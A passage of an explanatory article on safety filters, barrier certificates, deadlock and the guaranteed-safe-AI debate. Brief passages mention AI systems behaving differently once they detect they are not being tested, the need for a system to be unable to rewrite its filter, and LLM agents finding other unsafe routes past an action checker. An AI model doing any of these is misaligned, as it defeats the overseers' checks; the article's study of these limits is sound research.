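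A later paper closed the gap in the proof. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, constructed 81 controllers that share one certificate. The vector z contains the quadcopter's 14 tracking errors, such as its deviations from the planned position and speed. Controller i makes these errors change at the rate A_i·z, apart from a disturbance caused by the planned path. The certificate is a function

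V(z) = zᵀPz,

with a single matrix P for which A_iᵀP + P·A_i is negative definite for every i. Without the disturbance, V then falls under every controller, whichever one the policy selects. The protected set contains all errors with V(z) ≤ ρ, so the barrier function is h = ρ − V. If the path is smooth enough, the decrease in V outweighs the disturbance at the boundary, and the set is forward invariant under any sequence of switches.

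In 700 simulated flights that started at up to 90 percent of the permitted V, the quadcopter never left the set. The flights included trained policies, random switching and a fixed controller. In the main test, the average hovering error was 13.3 mm with the fixed controller and 10.9 mm with the trained policies. The certificate covers only tracking errors, and it assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits.

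Tsai and colleagues also trained policies on a second list of controllers, each stable on its own, for which they found no shared certificate. These policies also flew safely under ideal conditions. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, they stayed within the physical safety limits in only 2 percent of flights, while the policies trained on the certified list did so in every flight. However, the certificate does not cover delays, and the second list's more aggressive controllers may explain the difference. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, none of the policies stayed safe.

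The shared certificate also limits what the policy can learn. The policy can only choose among the 81 controllers, and a list with a wider range of behaviour may have no shared certificate. For the car, every action except full braking is unsafe at the edge of the kernel, so a fixed list could contain only full braking.

### Evidence about the policy alone

Proving that a policy is safe without a filter requires showing that it satisfies the one-step condition at every state of S. The verification methods for learned certificates can do this for some small systems, and the corner check of Bouvier and colleagues does it for a restricted kind of policy. Retraining changes the weights, so engineers must repeat the proof each time. Most learned policies have no such proof, so the evidence of safety has to come from tests.

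Engineers can gather some of this evidence with the filter on. If the filter makes no correction during an episode, the policy alone would have produced the same episode. The unfiltered policy is therefore no more likely to leave S during an episode than a valid filter is to make at least one correction. Observing 299 independent episodes without a correction supports the same conclusion about the policy alone as the 299 failure-free hours in the earlier example.

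This bound is useful only when corrections are rare. If each step has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being corrected by the filter, 99.3 percent of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one correction. Filtered episodes are then poor evidence of what the policy would do alone, because after the first correction the machine is in a state that the policy would not have reached by itself.

The calculation also requires a record of what the policy proposed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that take part in their own improvement, recommends that logs distinguish proposed actions from executed ones, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. Without this distinction, the car that always proposes full acceleration would leave the same record as a car whose policy brakes correctly by itself.

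## What a system that never fails can still get wrong

If all five premises of the proof hold, the system never enters the failure set. It may still never finish its task, need far more correction than necessary, or cause a harm that nobody included in the failure set.

### Coming to rest behind an obstacle

A parked car satisfies the one-step condition forever, because its margin never changes. Forward invariance therefore doesn't require progress toward a goal. Engineers usually leave progress to the policy, but a filter can stop a machine that would have reached its goal under the policy alone.

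A robot moves in a plane, and its policy sets its velocity directly. The policy always drives straight toward the goal, at a speed in m/s equal to the remaining distance in metres. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m has its centre 3 m from the goal, and the robot approaches from the far side, along the line through the obstacle's centre and the goal. At the obstacle's edge, 4 m from the goal, the policy commands 4 m/s straight into the obstacle. The filter has to remove all motion into the obstacle, and the command contains no sideways motion, so the nearest allowed velocity is zero and the robot comes to rest there. It never leaves, because the policy and the filter depend only on the state, which no longer changes.

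Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call such a point an undesired equilibrium. They study continuous time with unlimited actions and a policy that reaches the goal from every state when unfiltered. In this setting, the filter creates undesired equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set, at states where its correction exactly cancels the motion under the policy. Changing α or choosing another barrier function for the same set does not remove them.

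The example's resting point is unstable. If the robot touches the edge just one degree to the side, it slides around the obstacle and is free after about 1.7 seconds, so a little noise is enough to free it. Now suppose the policy corrects sideways deviations five times as strongly as it moves forward. Without an obstacle, this policy also reaches the goal from any starting point. With the filter, a robot on the edge within 41 degrees of the far point slides back to that point and stays there. That noise no longer helps, because the policy keeps pulling the robot back.

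This second policy has three false resting points: the stable one at the far point and an unstable one 41 degrees to either side. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for a single bounded obstacle in a plane, the number of false resting points is odd and the unstable ones outnumber the stable ones by exactly one. The theorem excludes borderline cases that are neither stable nor saddle points. The best a designer can achieve is therefore a single false resting point that is unstable.

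### Endless circling and unbounded motion

If an obstacle has a flat edge, every point along a segment of that edge can be a resting point. In three dimensions, a filtered system can also circle forever. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1, centred 2 units from the goal, and a system that spirals toward the goal when nothing is in the way. With the filter on, the system can follow a ring of radius 0.92 on the far side of the sphere. In two dimensions, a steep enough linear α rules out such cycles.

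Some safe sets force the system's state to grow without bound. Consider a vehicle on a straight track with position p and velocity v, and the safety rule v ≥ p − 1. A vehicle at rest at p = 0 obeys this rule. At p = 2, however, the rule requires a velocity of at least 1, and the required velocity increases as the vehicle moves forward. A vehicle that starts at p = 2 has a position of at least 1 + e^t after t seconds, under any controller that enforces the rule. Nobody would choose this rule for a real vehicle, but Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer actions than state variables has a safe set with this defect. If the unsafe region is bounded, a steep enough α keeps the trajectories bounded.

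### Optimising the policy and the filter together

Some false resting points depend on the policy, so a designer can remove them through training. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) adjust three things together: a linear policy, the slope of α, and the weights the filter uses to measure the distance between two actions. Changing these weights changes the direction in which the filter pushes. Each round of training simulates 512 trajectories with the filter on and changes the parameters to bring the system closer to its goal. The update rule guarantees that every intermediate policy would still reach the goal without a filter. Training leaves the barrier function, and therefore the safe set, unchanged.

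They tested the method on a robot with commanded velocity in a plane:

| Surroundings | False resting points before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | one stable, one unstable | none observed |
| One round obstacle | a stable one | no stable one |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | three stable, one unstable | only unstable ones |

After training, every sampled trajectory reached the goal. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, and sampling trajectories cannot rule out a remaining stable resting point. Kushwaha and Biron's review lists deadlock among the open problems of hard barrier filters. The optimality theorem for perfect filters does not rule out deadlock, because it describes the best policy behind the filter, which training may not find.

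### Small corrections that lead to larger ones

The usual filter makes the smallest correction at each step, but this doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s and its policy always coasts. A filter with κ = 1 does nothing for the first 10 m and then brakes fully, at 5 m/s², for 20 steps. The squared corrections add up to 20·5² = 500. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from the start also stops the car at the wall, and although this takes 40 steps, the squared corrections add up to only 40·2.5² = 250.

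Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network W(x) to estimate the smallest total correction that the system will need from state x onward. The filter uses it to calculate

r(x, u) = ‖u − π(x)‖² + W(f(x, u)) − W(x).

This is the cost of the present correction plus the change in the estimated future cost. If W were exact, r would be zero for the best action and nonnegative for every other action that satisfies the one-step condition. The filter then solves

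minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² + λ·max{0, r(x, u) − η}² over u in U, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(x),

where λ sets the weight of the learned term and η is a tolerance. The barrier condition remains hard and the learned term is only a penalty. An inaccurate network can therefore make the corrections larger than necessary, but it cannot make the filter choose an unsafe action.

Adding up r over a flight also gives a check on performance. The W terms cancel except at the two ends, so the total correction over N steps is at most

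W(x(0)) − W(x(N)) + N·η + the sum of all excesses of r over η.

An engineer can calculate this bound after the flight without knowing how accurate W is.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the method on a simplified quadrotor model that had to pass two spherical obstacles. They trained the network on 7,619 examples and ran 100 flights of 90 steps from new starting states:

| Filter | Average total squared correction | Average computing time per step |
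|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Barrier filter guided by a learned task value | 188.8 | 0.50 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Barrier filter that plans 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The new filter corrected the policy's commands less than the ordinary one did in every flight, and two more networks trained from different random starting points gave almost the same reduction. With all four filters, the quadrotor stayed safe and reached the goal. In one flight, the policy's first command was safe and the ordinary filter passed it unchanged, but the new filter changed it slightly. The total correction over that flight fell from 218.0 to 93.6, and the smallest clearance rose from 6 to 22 cm.

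The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results do not show how the network would perform in a new environment. The network also estimates corrections for one particular policy, so its estimates become outdated if that policy is still learning. The filter sometimes changes safe actions, which means it is not perfect in the optimality theorem's sense and the theorem does not cover it.

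### Harms that nobody listed

A barrier function can guarantee only that the system stays in the set it describes. A self-driving car might have a map of every obstacle in a narrow street, with h defined as the distance to the nearest one minus the stopping distance. The car stops behind a delivery van that is blocking the lane, and an ambulance then arrives from behind and cannot pass. The car could pull into a driveway, but the one-step condition doesn't require it to. Standing still keeps h constant and satisfies the condition for as long as the van stays there, so the car would log no safety violation even if the patient died.

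Adding the ambulance to the failure set changes the problem more than adding another wall would. The state must include the ambulance's position and speed, and the designer has to decide how long a delay counts as a failure. Being able to brake fully also no longer proves that a safe action exists. If failure means blocking an ambulance for more than ten seconds, a parked car boxed in by traffic may already be in a doomed state.

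A learned model can discard information relevant to safety before anyone writes h. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues distinguish information that is sufficient for a task from information that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A model trained only to predict what matters for the task may treat them as the same state. For example, such a model could discard a siren because it hardly affects how far the car will get in the next second. Learned failure labels can also miss a harm if the people who label the data overlook it.

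### Assumptions about other people and machines

On a road, the next state depends on what other drivers do as well as on the car's own action. A proof has to assume limits on their behaviour, and the size of the safe set depends heavily on these limits. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 m/s. The rear car reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop. The gap it must keep depends on how hard the designer assumes the front car can brake:

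| Assumption about the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| may stop instantly | 50 m |

The first gap is too small if the front car has better brakes than the designer assumed. The last gap, 50 m, is safe even if the front car hits a wall, but other drivers will move into it on a busy road. If the designer also allows for drivers who ram the car on purpose, there may be no safe state on the road.

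Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. A safety estimate based on a million miles of earlier driving might then no longer hold. A worst-case proof would still hold as long as the drivers stay within its assumed limits, but the car might make little progress, because drivers who know that it always yields can keep cutting in front of it. Two robots with valid filters can also block each other. If they meet in a narrow corridor and neither policy ever backs up, both stop and remain safe, but neither gets through.

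### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to give AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that engineers seek for controllers. Their design has three parts, each with a counterpart in a safety filter:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It corresponds to the dynamics f together with bounds on the disturbances.
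- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, as the permitted set does.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a filter, this is the proof that h is valid.

The guarantee can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as the computation continues. But the world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

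They mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour and a system may behave differently once it detects that it is no longer in a test. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

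### The objection that nobody can write the world model

The best-known written criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats arise in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

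Open-ended tasks are even harder to model. Dickson argues that a model would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The designer of a chatbot whose answer might spread misinformation would not know which part of the world to model, since the user could send the answer to anyone. The failure set is also unclear, because a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

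Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes a shorter version of the argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort analysing specific threats directly, although he considers formal verification useful alongside other methods.

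### The replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal, concedes that a model never matches the world exactly but argues that it only has to allow for everything that can happen. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, a robust filter's bounds on model error can be correct without giving the exact error.

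For the virus, the reply suggests asking the narrower question of whether any protein the virus encodes can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, and nobody needs to simulate a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a certified set far smaller than the viability kernel excludes states that could be kept safe. The test also covers only one kind of harm, and Dickson notes that somebody could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

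The reply also relies on backup controllers. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, and does not have to analyse the main AI system. Like a predictive safety filter, this design requires a known set of states in which the backup can keep the system safe. A power grid may have such a set, but a software agent may not, because stopping it does not undo an email it has sent or a file it has published.

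A monitor can compare the model's predictions with observations and switch to the backup if they disagree. This helps with gradual errors, but at the edge of the viability kernel, detecting an error after the step is too late.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. The reply calls natural language too open a domain for a formal definition of safety and considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. The two sides still disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI these areas cover. The reply argues that securing critical infrastructure would leave hostile people and hostile AI systems with fewer ways to cause large-scale harm.

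### Theorems about the limits of verification

Several papers use the theory of computation to study the limits of safety certification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite formal verifier can certify all policy-compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity, however much computing power it has. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that a system that can modify itself without limit can be certified to remain safe only if it has ceased to be general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for programs that act as gatekeepers for AI agents.

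These results rule out a verifier that recognises every safe system. A safety filter doesn't need one, because it may reject safe actions as long as it accepts no unsafe ones. A general AI system behind such a filter is no longer fully general in what it can do, which agrees with the conclusion about self-modifying systems. The system must also be unable to alter the filter, since rewriting it could void the guarantee.

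### Where the work stands

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but describes world models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models themselves, in a form a verifier can analyse. It points to learned models whose error researchers can measure. A proof that uses such a model would need the same kind of error bound as one that uses a robot's learned dynamics.

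The British research funder ARIA has tried to apply the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, initially led by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for using powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme was dropping its plan to train specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme also extended its tools beyond the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification.

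In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, which is better suited to proofs because a program's code is already a formal object, although the hardware that runs it is not. Ammann cites a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check.

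Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) write in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that the specification is already the bottleneck for agents built on large language models. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey covers research from 2022 to May 2026, so newer models may do better. Dantas and Nowroozi found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

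Dantas and Nowroozi also describe an experiment in which a checker blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and Nowroozi therefore rank enforcing safety over whole plans, instead of single actions, among the most important open problems. A check on single actions covers only the next step unless there is a set of states in which the agent can always remain safe.
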